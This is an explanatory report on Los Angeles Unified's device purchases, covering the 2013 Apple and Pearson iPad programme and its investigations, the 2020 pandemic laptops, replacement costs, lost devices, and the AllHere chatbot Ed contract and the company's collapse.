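He had a point about the schools. Broadacres, an elementary school in Carson and one of the first two to get iPads, had no wireless internet and few working computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD launches its drive to equip every student with iPads* (2013). The district hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR) to evaluate the programme. AIR's report, *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), noted that federal civil rights officials had identified 29 of the first 47 schools as having unequal teaching resources.

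Deasy was also in a hurry because California had adopted the Common Core, a set of standards for English and maths, and students would start taking the matching state tests on computers in 2015. The district had discussed a larger, paid trial of new digital lessons for the autumn of 2012, but dropped it. In *Common Core Technology Project*, a memo to the board, Deasy (2014) explained that he didn't want some students to have an advantage over others with the tests so close. His motive was decent, but the trial would probably have exposed many of the problems that followed.

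In February 2013 the board voted to spend $50 million of bond money on tablets for 47 schools, the first step in a $500 million programme, according to Education Week's *L.A. Students to Get Computing Devices* (2013). On 18 June the board voted 6-0, with little discussion, to approve a $30 million contract with Apple. Deasy left the room because he owned 15 Apple shares, worth $7,793.70.

### What each iPad cost

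The district asked for devices with a curriculum already loaded. Mark Hovatter, its chief facilities executive, told Herold (2013) in *Q&A* that the district had "forced a marriage" between Apple and the education publisher Pearson. Apple held the contract, and Pearson, as its subcontractor, supplied the Common Core System of Courses, a set of digital lessons in English and maths that it was still writing.

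The price also covered a case, a limited three-year warranty, technical help, training and one Apple TV for every 20 students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *School iPads to cost nearly $100 more each, revised budget shows* (2013). Officials and reporters quoted several prices, mostly because they counted different things.

| Price per iPad | What it covered |
|---|---|
| $1,125 | Apple's first bid, with a five-year guarantee |
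| $678 | The final three-year deal, with a volume discount, before tax |
| $744 | The same deal with tax and a recycling fee |
| $768 to $770 | The same deal with tax and fees but no discount |
| $504 | A model without the curriculum, for state tests, before tax |
| $499 | A similar iPad in an Apple store |

The iPads in the first schools cost about $768 each, though the district had quoted $678 for months. The lower price depended on a discount that would begin only after the district had paid Apple $400 million, which meant buying nearly 520,000 iPads. The district never came close to buying that many.

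The district planned to buy roughly 650,000 iPads, and officials' estimate of half a billion dollars for the devices was about right. The iPads would have cost $441 million at $678 each, or $484 million at the taxed price of $744. Even without the discount, the total would have been $499 million.

The whole plan had a budget of about $1 billion. Half of that was for training, better internet access in schools and other costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More questions on L.A. Unified’s iPad program, but few answers*. Later reports put the total at $1.3 billion. The Indianapolis Recorder's *L.A. schools lost a billion dollars on a failed tech experiment* split this into $500 million for devices and software and $800 million for networks, which suggests the budget grew because of the networks.

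The Recorder's headline greatly overstates the loss on the tablets. *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula* (Molnar, 2015) reported that the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads by April 2015. That is about 15% of the planned spending on devices. The average price was about $612, so many of the iPads were probably the cheaper models for testing, although Molnar described them all as loaded with Pearson courses. The network upgrades would work with any make of computer.

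Whether $768 was too much depends on the value of the curriculum. The district paid one of the highest prices among the school systems that reporters contacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Unified surveys prices others pay for iPads, similar devices* (2014). But a committee led by board member Mónica Ratliff found that $768 was less than the total retail price of everything in the package if bought separately. It also found that $150 to $300 of each payment went to Pearson, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *L.A. District’s Contract With Apple, Pearson Criticized in Report* (2014). The district got no value for that money if teachers didn't use Pearson's lessons.

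### Tablets bought with construction bonds

The district paid for the iPads almost entirely with school-construction bonds. Taxpayers would need more than two decades to repay the bonds, but the warranties and the Pearson licence would expire in July 2016.

The district's independent bond lawyers approved this use of the money. Ratliff's committee found no evidence that it was illegitimate but noted that the lawyers had relied on assumptions that might not hold. The citizens' committee that oversees the bonds also accepted that the purchase was legal.

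The bonds did some practical damage, however, because the district couldn't legally use them for textbooks or teacher training. It had hired 14 former classroom teachers to help schools use the iPads. Until the district added money from its general fund in June 2014, they could work only with each school's leadership team, which was at most a tenth of its teachers. So the district could borrow money for a tablet for every teacher but not for lessons in how to teach with it. (Apple and Pearson provided two or three days of training as part of the deal.)

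The district also had no settled way to pay for replacements. Officials had hoped to use the textbook budget, about $50 million a year. That would come to $150 million over the three-year warranty, less than a third of the cost of 650,000 new iPads. And the state still required schools to buy textbooks.

Matt Hill, the district's chief strategy officer, later suggested using leftover construction money, asking voters for a local or state bond, or saving $100 per child each year from the general fund. The bonds already covered only about a quarter of the repairs schools would need over the next few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding for L.A. Unified’s iPad program uncertain after three years*. Voters kept telling Scott Folsom, a member of the bond oversight committee, that they were so upset about the iPads that they would never support another bond.

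### What went wrong in the classroom

The first iPads reached schools in late August 2013. Within weeks, students at three high schools had worked out how to delete the internet filter with two keystrokes. Newspapers reported that more than 300 students did so, while the AIR evaluators counted 185 devices. The district took the iPads back from students at the three schools and stopped everyone else from taking theirs home. This was the programme's most famous problem but one of the easiest to fix, and an update that September prevented students from removing the filter.

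The Pearson curriculum was a bigger problem. Schools received only a few sample lessons for each grade in the first year. In March 2014, eight months after the district signed the contract, a closed presentation to board members and others showed that lessons and whole units were still missing in every grade. Staff at five schools told the evaluators that they had trouble logging in, and others complained that the app took too long to download.

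Deasy disputed that the courses were unfinished. He wrote that California had approved Pearson's maths programme, and that the company couldn't have submitted partial courses for approval. But the state reviewed materials only through eighth grade and wouldn't consider English until 2015. An administrator at one high school told the evaluators that the app had no high school maths.

In May 2014, Margolin and colleagues visited 192 classrooms in schools that were part of the iPad programme and saw the Pearson curriculum app in use in one of them, for a lesson on fractions. News reports often give the figure as one in 245, which slightly exaggerates the failure because it includes 53 classrooms in schools outside the programme. The visits lasted only 12 to 15 minutes each and took place in the last month of the school year. Even so, the observers would have seen the app far more often if teachers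 had been using it regularly.

The iPads themselves were used more. Evaluators saw them in use in 48% of the programme classrooms they visited, but saw none in use at three of the 15 programme schools. Use was highest in elementary schools and lowest in high schools. Over a month, 82% of student devices connected to the district's network at least once.

Teachers most often used technology to teach the whole class at once, usually by projecting a worksheet or a writing prompt, which they could have done with a document camera instead of an iPad. About 59% of the apps downloaded to student devices were for games, music and other entertainment. But the iPads came with up to 27 educational apps, so the downloads don't show how students spent their time.

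Some teachers did find good uses for the iPads. Several schools praised ST Math and Lexia Core5, practice programs that adjust to each student's level. At one school, shy students who rarely raised their hands began answering questions in a class chat, and then started speaking up too.

Staff who ran the programme told the evaluators that the rush to hand out iPads had crowded out nearly everything else. Each iPad took about five minutes to set up, and people who should have been training teachers were doing this work instead. One district leader said of the training, "we barely had one".

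The second year was only somewhat better. *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015) found that technology use seemed more frequent but that teachers used it in much the same ways as before. Some schools didn't get their devices until January or February 2015, and 40% of the programme's elementary schools lacked enough bandwidth. The evaluators had planned to examine early effects on students but dropped the question because the programme kept changing. Their two reports show that the district carried out the plan badly, but not whether the iPads helped or harmed learning.

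A US Department of Education review also blamed a lack of resources and inadequate planning of classroom use, according to MacRumors' *Federal Review Blames Lack of Resources and Planning* (2015).

### What the emails show

On 22 August 2014 the public radio station KPCC published emails between district leaders and the two companies. Deasy and his deputy, Jaime Aquino, had been talking to Apple and Pearson long before the district invited bids. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD officials had close ties with Apple, Pearson execs, records show* (2014) quoted many of the messages:

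- **August 2011:** Deasy and two aides visit Apple in Cupertino. An Apple sales representative calls their participation "historic".
- **December 2011:** An Apple vice president asks to interview Deasy on video. Deasy films a promotional video for the iPad that month. Around this time, he and Aquino choose the iPad as the only device for a pilot at 13 schools.
- **22 May 2012:** Marjorie Scardino, Pearson's chief executive, tells Deasy, "I really can't wait to work with you."
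- **24 May 2012:** Aquino tells Pearson he thinks "we would have to make sure that your bid is the lowest one."
- **2 July 2012:** Deasy tells Scardino that he has met Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who is committed to a partnership with Pearson, and that Apple will present a price plan.
- **March 2013:** Formal bidding begins.

Aquino's sentence about the lowest bid was the most damaging. He later said he was only explaining how bidding works, and Deasy called it standard industry guidance. That is possible, but Aquino took for granted that this supplier should win, which is odd in an explanation of the rules. In the same exchange, he also doubted whether the district could legally sign an agreement before reviewing the finished product. He seems to have been looking for a lawful way to hire a company he had already chosen.

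Aquino had also worked for Pearson. The district's ethics rules required employees to wait a year before getting involved in contracts with a former private employer, and Aquino had been at the district for less than a year when he discussed prices with the company. The Los Angeles Times called this a possible violation. Deasy replied that the district's lawyers had allowed Aquino to meet Pearson's foundation. But by Deasy's account, Aquino had asked the lawyers about an unpaid trial of the lessons, not about the price of a contract.

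Deasy said he had done nothing improper. He told the Los Angeles Times that the conversations were only about a small pilot, and he said in his memo to the board that everyone had obeyed the "cone of silence", a ban on contact with vendors once bidding opened. He argued that superintendents should meet suppliers before then to learn what they are developing. He said he had met many other suppliers, and that the district had also offered a free trial to Amplify, a competitor.

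He was right that a superintendent may talk to companies, and the emails don't show him or Aquino interfering once bidding began. His account of the earlier talks is less convincing. In a report that Downes reproduced, KPCC found that the talks covered a price of about $160 million over five years, which is far too much for a pilot in a few schools. KPCC also found that the officials had discussed teacher training and technical support in terms that resembled the district's later request for bids, according to Texas Public Radio (2014).

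The bidding rules may have mattered more than the emails. Ratliff's committee found that some of the rules appeared to fit Apple's and Pearson's products better than any need the district had shown. One rule required content designed from the start for the Common Core. Deasy wrote in his memo that the other publishers he had talked to were mostly putting old textbooks online, and that he was excited because Pearson was starting from scratch. If he was right, this rule gave Pearson a large advantage over most competitors. All three finalists offered Pearson's lessons, and two offered iPads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top L.A. Unified officials worked with Apple/Pearson before iPad deal* (2014).

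Staff also cut the required warranty from five years to three after narrowing the field from 13 bidders to three. Hovatter defended the change, saying that nearly all the bidders had roughly doubled their prices to cover the longer warranty. The change saved a great deal of money, but the companies already eliminated never got to bid on the cheaper terms.

A panel of more than 30 people scored the bids. Ratliff's committee reported that one panelist owned Apple stock, didn't disclose it and stayed on the panel. It also reported, based on a facilities official's account, that Aquino had no influence over the choice of Pearson.

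About 500 teachers, 49 of them from Los Angeles, attended a conference that Pearson held in Palm Springs in the summer of 2012. Each got an iPad loaded with Pearson's lessons, which is the closest thing in these accounts to a gift from a vendor. Deasy wrote that the Los Angeles teachers had signed forms making the iPads district property and that Aquino hadn't attended the conference. He also said Apple hadn't paid him for the video.

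### Deasy's departure and the investigations

On 25 August 2014, three days after KPCC's report, Deasy told the board that the district would stop buying under the Apple contract and invite new bids. The decision left 27 schools without the iPads they had been expecting for their students.

The district's inspector general had already looked into the purchase once, but that inquiry covered only the formal bidding, which began in March 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calls grow for wider inquiry into bidding on L.A. Unified iPad project* (2014). County prosecutors had reviewed the findings for a criminal conflict of interest and closed the matter in March 2014 without charges, a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (2014). Neither review was designed to examine the talks of 2011 and 2012. The emails led the inspector general to reopen the inquiry, according to a KPCC article quoted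 on the education historian Diane Ravitch's blog (2014).

In early October the bond oversight panel refused to approve another $42 million for computers because the district hadn't proved that it urgently needed them, according to Education Week's *Oversight Panel Refuses to Fund New L.A. Computers* (2014). *L.A. iPad Investigation Report to Remain Confidential; Superintendent Resigns* (Molnar, 2014) reports that the board voted 4-3 on 14 October to keep the inspector general's report confidential. Ratliff, who voted to release it, argued that secrecy would only increase suspicion. Deasy resigned two days later.

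A federal grand jury subpoenaed the district's records on the bidding in November. In December FBI agents took 20 boxes of documents, and Ramon Cortines, Deasy's successor, cancelled the Apple contract the next day. He later dropped the goal of giving every student a tablet, calling the programme unaffordable. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the bond market, also questioned the district about the iPads, according to LA School Report's *Common Core Technology Project committee*.

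The criminal investigation ended in February 2017 without charges. David Holmquist, the district's general counsel, said the US Attorney's Office had notified the district that the case was closed. An FBI spokeswoman confirmed that the investigation had concluded and that agents were returning the evidence (Favot, 2017, *Federal inquiry into LAUSD’s iPad program ends with no charges*). Law enforcement sources also confirmed the decision to close the case to the Los Angeles Times. Prosecutors didn't explain the decision, and they had never said whom they were investigating.

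### The settlement with Pearson

In April 2015, Los Angeles Unified's lawyers wrote to Apple that the district was "extremely dissatisfied" with Pearson's work and wanted a refund for licences it had been unable to use, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *L.A. District Demands Refund for Pearson Curriculum on Apple’s iPads* (2015). Pearson acknowledged early problems but stood by its performance.

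The district had to negotiate with Apple and Lenovo because they held the contracts. Lenovo had sold the district other devices with Pearson's software. Under a tentative deal in September 2015, Apple would pay $4.2 million and Lenovo would take $2.2 million off a bill, according to American School & University's *Settlement over iPad software could net Los Angeles district $6.4 million* (2015). Pearson then agreed to cover the whole amount, according to LAist's *LAUSD iPad settlement now coming out of Pearson’s pocket*.

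The final settlement was $6.45 million, according to *Pearson to Pay L.A. Schools $6.5 Million Over Botched Digital Curriculum* (Herold, 2015). This was less than a tenth of what the district had paid Apple by April, but most of that money had bought working iPads. Ratliff's committee estimated that Pearson had received between $4.5 million and $9 million for the first 30,000 iPads alone, so the refund probably didn't cover everything the district had spent on the lessons. The district described the settlement as "amicable". It was a refund for a product and has no bearing on whether anyone rigged the bidding.

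### Bribery, improper bidding or poor planning

The public evidence doesn't support a claim of bribery, which would mean that a company gave an official something of value in return for help with the contract. When the case closed, the Los Angeles Times reported that no evidence had emerged that Deasy or Aquino gained financially from the choice of Apple and Pearson. Deasy's Apple shares were a tiny conflict of interest, which he disclosed, and he withdrew from the bidding because of them. Pearson's Palm Springs conference looks like ordinary marketing, though a cautious district would have bought its own iPads.

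The case that the bidding was improper is much stronger, at least if "improper" means unfair and not necessarily illegal. District leaders favoured two companies and discussed prices with them, and the district then wrote bidding rules that suited them. Each step has an innocent explanation, since officials who thought Pearson had the best product would naturally ask for something like it. But a competition is supposed to test that belief, and this one was poorly designed to do so. Ratliff's committee criticised the process and the appearance of favouritism but accused nobody of wrongdoing, which is about as far as the evidence allows.

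The lack of charges doesn't prove that the bidding was fair. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and an official can favour a company without committing a crime. Aquino's early talks with Pearson may have broken the district's ethics rules, which a federal grand jury wouldn't normally enforce. The inspector general's confidential report might have helped to settle these questions, though the first inquiry was too narrow to settle them all.

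The evidence of poor planning is by far the strongest, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The district bought lessons that Pearson hadn't finished, used long-term debt to pay for devices that would last three years, and handed out tablets faster than it could train teachers. Honest bidding would have fixed none of this. If another company had won with the same timetable and the same unfinished lessons, its devices would probably have gone unused too.

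## What devices did the district buy after the iPad plan ended?

Until 2020 Los Angeles Unified bought devices mostly for testing carts and for particular schools. Within weeks of the pandemic closing its buildings, it ordered enough for nearly every student. The largest single order that spring was for iPads, but the education historian Diane Ravitch's description of a laptop for every student still fits the 2020 purchases much better than the 2013 plan, which was mainly for tablets and reached only some schools.

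The table lists the main purchases other than the original iPads. Most of the table comes from LAUSD's *Information Technology Services 2023 Strategic Execution Plan* (2023), and the last row comes from Board Member Scott Schmerelson's *Here’s what happened at the meeting of the Board of Education* (2024).

| Board approval | Purchase | Devices | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Laptops for students and teachers at seven schools | About 19,300 | Bonds |
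| December 2014 | Devices in carts for state tests | 18,875 | Bonds |
| April 2016 | Matching grants for 242 schools to buy their own | Not listed | Bonds |
| June 2020 | Devices for learning at home | Up to 200,000 | $77.4 million, from bonds and then COVID relief |
| June 2024 | Replacements for staff and some students | Not listed | $116 million |

### Testing carts and a second attempt

When Ramon Cortines gave up the goal of one device per student in February 2015, 58 schools had more than 90,000 iPads (Herold, 2015, *L.A. Shifts Gears Over Computers-for-All-Students Policy*). The district had bought roughly 120,000, and the rest were presumably in testing carts elsewhere.

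The district also stopped insisting on one device for everyone. Mónica Ratliff's committee had complained that nobody had shown evidence that tablets were best for all students. Largely at the committee's urging, the district agreed to try a mix of laptops and Chromebooks in high schools, according to Education Week (2014). Herold described tests at 21 more high schools, but the district's later record lists laptops for only seven schools, so the district seems to have cut back the trial.

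The district bought many of its devices in these years because students now took state tests on computers. Even schools that did not want one-to-one programmes needed devices for a few weeks each spring. The bond-funded programme for classroom devices ran from the first iPads in 2013 until 2019 and cost about $167 million in total, including carts and training.

In 2018 officials tried again to give every student a device. They wanted $150 million in bond money for an "empowered learner program" with several kinds of cheaper devices and software from several companies (Schaffhauser, 2018, *LA Unified Promotes CS Education; Conflicted on 1-to-1 Devices*). Officials said they had learned from the iPad plan, according to LAist's *LAUSD may try again to give an iPad or computer*. The bond oversight committee unanimously rejected the proposal. The school board could have overruled the committee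 but doesn't appear to have done so.

With hindsight, the committee's refusal was damaging, because the plan would have given students many more laptops before March 2020. The plan had also fixed at least two of the iPad programme's faults, its price and its dependence on one publisher. But it still relied on bonds, as the district had in 2013, and the committee objected to that. The committee also had no reason to expect a pandemic.

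### The emergency purchases of 2020

On 10 March 2020 the board gave staff emergency powers to make deals with vendors, including no-bid contracts. Austin Beutner, then superintendent, used those powers to commit $100 million to devices, internet connections and training for all students who needed them, a promise he set out in *Austin Beutner Address to the School Community*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Coronavirus closures at L.A. Unified extend to May 1* (2020) that the spending could threaten the district's solvency.

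As many as a third of the district's students may have lacked both a computer and broadband at home, according to LAist's *In LAUSD, 'Just About Every' Student Now Has A Laptop To Use* (2020). Without a device, these students could not attend school while classes were online.

LAist's *The Big Winners From LAUSD's Emergency Coronavirus Spending* described a district memo showing that more than $70 million of the first $112.3 million in emergency spending went to technology. Apple received $37.7 million for iPads. Arey Jones, a longtime supplier of school computers, received about $22 million, nearly all of it for Chromebooks and Windows devices. Verizon and T-Mobile shared $7 million for internet connections, and Amazon sold the district 131,000 pairs of headphones.

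The memo didn't include the number of iPads. If the district got all 200,000 devices for its $77.4 million budget, they cost an average of $387 each. At that price, Apple's order would have been for about 97,000 iPads, or nearly half of the devices. One Arey Jones order was for 22,000 devices at $6.9 million, or about $314 each. Both prices are well below the $768 package price of the first iPads.

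The district already owned about 300,000 devices. With up to 200,000 more, it had roughly half a million, probably enough for every student at the time if the old ones still worked.

By 11 May, Beutner was ready to call the problem solved. The district counted nearly 96% of elementary students and 98% of secondary students as connected. At least for elementary schools, this meant that a student had a laptop and internet and could log in to the sites with their assignments. A family's own computer would presumably count, yet the percentages are often used as the share of students with a district device. The district had also missed some families. Stephanie Montalbo had asked her daughter's middle school for a laptop in April, and a month later the girl was still borrowing a neighbour's.

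A more recent percentage doesn't seem to be public. The district's 2023 technology plan describes a device for every student. That was the aim of the purchases, and every student may well have had one. The policy ended in August 2026, when the district took devices away from the youngest children under its new screen-time rules.

In 2020 Los Angeles did much the same as other districts, although it had been unusual in 2013. Gecker (2026) writes in *America's tech-filled classrooms are facing a backlash against school-assigned devices* that when the 2021-22 school year began, 96% of American public schools reported having given devices to students who needed them. The share with one-to-one programmes may have been lower, since some schools could have lent laptops only to students without one. But Langreo and Prothero described one-to-one programmes as nearly universal by the end of the pandemic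 expansion.

### Who paid for the pandemic devices

Staff bought the devices before finding the money for them. In April 2020 they asked the bond committee for more than $77 million, and it agreed. Its members thought bonds were the wrong way to buy computers but said they were making an exception for the emergency, according to LAist's *Oversight Panel Calls On LAUSD To Make Its Student Laptop Program Sustainable*. They asked for regular reports on who was getting the devices and a long-term plan to replace them. Rachel Greene, who chaired the committee, warned that continuing at this rate would become "a challenge to the existence of the bond program itself".

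The school board approved the project on 9 June, almost three months after the first orders.

The district later moved the entire cost of these laptops to COVID relief funds and returned the $77.4 million to its bond programme. So, unlike the iPads, the laptops won't take property owners decades to repay, despite the impression given by coverage from that spring. A one-time grant was a much better match for a one-time emergency. But it left nothing for the next set of devices, and Beutner had already told LAist that providing working ones was "a forever thing".

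### The cost of replacing them

Education Week (2025) noted that schools typically replace student devices every three to five years and that the federal relief money has expired. On that schedule, the devices the district bought in 2020 were due for replacement between 2023 and 2025.

In May 2024 Soheil Katal, the district's chief information officer, went back to the bond committee with a $116 million project called TechRefresh. The first phase would replace teachers' and administrators' computers, which the district had neglected during the pandemic and now considered a security risk. The next phase would replace student devices near the end of their lives. A further phase would cover everything else, but the district had not yet found the money for it.

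Robert Campbell, who represents the county auditor's office on the committee, objected to using long-term debt to pay for what he regarded as maintenance and supplies. Other members shared his concern, according to the minutes (LAUSD School Construction Bond Citizens' Oversight Committee, *Regular Meeting*, 2024). Three members voted for the project, five voted against and two abstained. The school board approved it anyway on 18 June.

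Campbell was right about the debt. A laptop that lasts five years is a running cost, and the committee had asked four years earlier for a plan to pay for replacements. The district argued that it had old machines on its network and state tests to run, which were good reasons to buy computers but poor reasons to borrow for them. But by 2024, refusing the money would have hurt students and teachers more than the officials who had failed to plan.

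The district doesn't appear to publish what its devices cost each year. As a rough estimate, buying one for each of today's 378,000 students at the 2020 average price of $387 would cost about $146 million, or $29 million to $49 million a year if the devices last three to five years. Matt Hill's old suggestion of setting aside $100 per child each year would raise about $38 million, near the middle of that range. Repairs, losses and support staff would add to the cost. In Education Week's national survey, more than a quarter of administrators said their school or district always paid for repairs or replacements, however the damage happened.

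Other California districts have started to cut this cost by taking devices back. Fresno spends $4 million a year repairing and replacing laptops, and has told its 40,000 elementary students to return the ones they take home, Gecker reported. Simi Valley, near Los Angeles, has put younger students' devices back in carts, partly for the same reason. The Los Angeles screen-time limits could also save money if elementary schools choose to have students share devices, although the district's board argued for the limits on other grounds.

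### Lost and untracked devices

The most detailed public audit of missing devices came earlier, in July 2014, when the district's inspector general reported that staff couldn't account for about $2.1 million of computers at 64 schools and offices (Blume, 2014, *L.A. Unified can’t account for $2 million in computers, audit says*). Auditors recorded 31% of the iPads they were looking for as missing or unaccounted for and saw only 29% in person. They found 85% of the desktops from one supplier, since desktops are rarely moved. District officials said they had found many of the missing devices after the audit, but the auditors didn't check this. The 64 sites were a small fraction of the district, so the total loss could have been larger.

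In 2022 an outside audit of the district's federal grants found that record-keeping was still weak. The Emergency Connectivity Fund, a federal programme for remote learning, paid for no more than one device per person. The district had bought devices with another relief grant and later moved some of the cost to this fund. The district's first list for the auditors showed 26 people with more than one device, and a corrected list showed ten, according to ProcurementExpress' *Finding 46874 (2022-004)* (2022).

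Ten people having a spare laptop is a trivial problem in a district this size. The more worrying problems are that the district had to correct the list at all and hadn't properly identified which equipment federal money had paid for. The auditors called this a "significant deficiency", a step below the most serious kind of weakness. They didn't question any costs because the district hadn't yet asked the fund for the money. The district accepted the finding, pointed to the urgency of the pandemic and promised more training from January 2023.

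There is less evidence about devices that sat unused after 2015. In 2017 the board approved a project to move "excess" devices from some one-to-one schools to others, so some schools had more than they needed. The district's 2023 plan gives a total of 272,330 devices deployed through its bond-approved projects, but that figure counts deliveries, not how many devices were used or still work.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of what happened to the district's pandemic devices. LAUSD Office of the Inspector General's *Recent OIG Reports* lists audits from August to November 2025 of food suppliers, builders and the district's fuel cards, among others, but none of student devices. Such an audit might find losses like those in Chicago, where the school district's inspector general reported that schools had marked at least 77,000 devices as lost or stolen in 2021-22 alone, according to Chalkbeat's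 *Inspector General urges overhaul of Chicago Public Schools’ ‘flawed’ tracking system* (2024). Los Angeles may have lost far fewer devices, or it may not have counted the ones it lost.

One aim of TechRefresh was to track devices better, and the project includes software to inventory student and staff devices, according to LAUSD's *TechRefresh*. The software is a sensible purchase, but the district bought it four years after handing out the devices it most needed to track.

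### No payoff allegation about these purchases

Criticism of the district's device purchases after the iPad plan ended concerns debt, poor records and planning. The press coverage, the federal audit finding and the bond committee's minutes contain no claim that Apple, Arey Jones or another supplier gave an official money or favours in return for an order.

The emergency powers of 2020 let staff skip competitive bidding, which removed some of the usual protection against favouritism. LAist didn't report which orders, if any, staff placed without bidding. Speed was a plausible reason to skip bidding, since school districts everywhere were competing for the same laptops in March 2020.

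In a separate criminal case, the Los Angeles County District Attorney alleges that the chief executive of Innive paid a district technology employee more than $3 million between 2018 and 2022, while the employee helped approve over $22 million in payments to the company, LAist reported. The contracts were mainly for work on the district's student data system, so the case does not concern its laptop purchases.

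### How the devices opened the way for software

A class that shares a cart of laptops can use a maths program twice a week, but the teacher can't set everyone homework on it. Once every student has a device at home, the district can buy each of them a licence and expect them all to log in. LAUSD's 2023 plan called devices a "cornerstone" of students' education because they gave access to digital curriculum, email, learning apps and state tests.

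In spring 2020, district staff used their emergency powers to buy 70,000 online course licences from Edgenuity for about $6.5 million, so that students could make up classes they had failed. The district was also finishing a learning management system, a site where teachers post lessons and grades and students open the digital materials the district has bought. The board had approved the system in 2017, well before every student had a device, so demand for software predated the laptops, but the laptops made it practical to use software for most schoolwork. Gecker reported that many schools nationwide moved money from textbooks and workbooks to digital products in these years.

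The new arrangement also made software easier to buy than it had been in 2013. The iPad contract had tied the lessons to the device, so a dispute over one became a dispute over both. After 2020 students already had devices, and the district could add products one at a time from different companies. These purchases could also attract less scrutiny, because the bond committee reviews only projects that use bond money and the district's rules largely exempt instructional materials from competition. In 2026 the board ordered a review of all classroom technology contracts, partly to catch up with those that had accumulated. The chatbot Ed was one of the products that students could use on devices they already had.

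## What went wrong with the chatbot Ed, and what is alleged about its contract?

Los Angeles Unified launched the chatbot Ed in March 2024 and paid about $3 million for it. The district shelved Ed about three months later because AllHere, the small Boston startup that built it, collapsed and could no longer pay its debts. Federal prosecutors then charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had promoted Ed. Carvalho denies any wrongdoing, and prosecutors don't appear to have charged him as of early December 2026.

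### What Ed was meant to do

Carvalho presented Ed as a personal assistant for every student in the district, and for their parents too. It was supposed to speed up learning and look after students' wellbeing at a time when many families were still struggling after the pandemic. At an education technology conference in San Diego in April 2024, he said Ed would speak 100 languages and told the audience that "he's going to fall in love with you", according to Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*. The result, he said, would be 540,000 "schools of one". (That number presumably included charter schools or adult students.)

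In a "school of one," each student gets help suited to their needs. An ordinary chatbot can tailor its help only to what the student types. To do more, Ed would have needed district records such as grades and attendance. This made it more ambitious than a homework helper and riskier to entrust to a new company.

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a Harvard graduate who had taught middle school maths, founded AllHere in 2016. Its earlier product sent text messages to students who were having trouble with attendance, schoolwork or their emotional wellbeing. Keierleber and Moore write that AllHere had little or no experience with artificial intelligence when it won the Los Angeles contract. This may be slightly harsh, since the company marketed its attendance product as AI, but that product was much simpler than what Carvalho was promising.

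### How AllHere got the contract

The contract began on 1 July 2023 and ran for two years, with options to extend it for up to three more, according to LA School Report. It was worth $6.2 million. A contract of that size required competing proposals and a board vote in advance. Carvalho has said that AllHere won the contract through the bidding the law requires and that he had no part in choosing the company.

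Both statements are hard to check because the district hadn't released the bids by March 2026. The 74, the education news site that published Keierleber and Moore's article, asked the district in September 2024 for every proposal it had received and for the documents showing how staff judged AllHere's qualifications. Seventeen months later, two weeks before the FBI searches, a paralegal in the district's legal office wrote to ask whether The 74 still wanted the records. Without them, outsiders can't tell who else bid, what scores the bids received, or whether anyone asked how a company of AllHere's size would deliver the product.

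A former member of the district's central office staff gave The 74 a calendar invitation to an hour-long "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters on 18 January 2023, five months before the board voted. Debra Kerr, an education technology saleswoman and a close friend of Carvalho's, had called the meeting. Smith-Griffin and several district officials were invited. The officials The 74 identified worked in communications, partnerships and fundraising, which is an odd group to assess software but would make more sense for a conversation about publicity or an early sales pitch. The 74 couldn't confirm that the meeting took place, and it didn't name Carvalho among those invited.

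An older calendar entry lists an hour-long meeting between Carvalho, Kerr and someone identified only as "SN" on 21 October 2022, with the location still to be decided. Carvalho was due in Florida that evening for another superintendent's retirement dinner. AllHere had won a contract with Miami-Dade's schools two days before the scheduled meeting, but nothing in The 74's account of the entry connects it to the company, and Carvalho and Kerr may have been meeting as friends.

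Kerr's son Richard, who joined AllHere as an account manager in 2022, told The 74 that he pitched the company to Los Angeles school leaders.

The invitation weakens Carvalho's account a little. If the meeting happened, a friend of his brought AllHere's chief executive into headquarters well before the board voted, and other bidders may not have had the same chance. But vendors often meet school officials, as Apple and Pearson did before the iPad contract, and Carvalho may not have attended this meeting, so it can't show that he influenced the scoring. The missing bid documents would be much more useful evidence than the calendar.

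### From the launch to the shutdown

Carvalho unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024 at the Roybal Learning Center. California governor Gavin Newsom and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass attended. Carvalho said the chatbot would be available "immediately" to 55,000 students at 101 schools, and the plan was to reach the whole district by autumn. He and Smith-Griffin spent much of that spring promoting it together at conferences.

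Few students seem to have used Ed. The pilot was first described as covering 55,000 students, and later as covering "a small number of schools" that each tried Ed with a sample of students and parents. In July 2024, the Los Angeles Times had trouble finding students or staff who had used any part of the system since the launch. The trial was short, lasting three months and ending in the summer holidays, but if it had reached 55,000 students, more people should have remembered it.

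AllHere collapsed in June 2024, and the district switched off the chatbot. By September the company was in Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-appointed trustee takes control of a failed company and sells what it owns to repay creditors.

The district had paid AllHere $3 million by then, a little under half of the contract's value. School officials said they had received what they paid for and that the district hadn't been harmed financially. Keierleber and Moore had difficulty verifying this because they couldn't establish what had happened to the software, and the district had not yet released AllHere's invoices. AllHere may have delivered everything the first half of the contract required, but the money may still have been wasted, because a chatbot that almost nobody uses isn't worth much.

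Ed ran too briefly, and with too few students, to show much about whether a chatbot can help students learn. The clearer lesson is about the supplier, since the district announced a launch to 55,000 students through a company that lasted only about three more months.

### What the whistleblower said about student data

A former AllHere manager told The 74 in 2024 that the company hadn't properly protected students' private information in its push to launch Ed. LA School Report writes that district investigators opened an inquiry about a year after the contract began, when they learned that the chatbot had put personal information at risk.

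If the manager was right, the fault was serious, because a chatbot built to use information about each student could expose more than what students chose to type. The timing makes the claim plausible, since a company that is short of money and has promised a public launch has a strong incentive to put off security work. But this is one former employee's account, and the district hasn't published a finding that confirms or rejects it. The complaint was about poor protection of student data, and there is no public evidence that an outsider obtained or misused any student's records.

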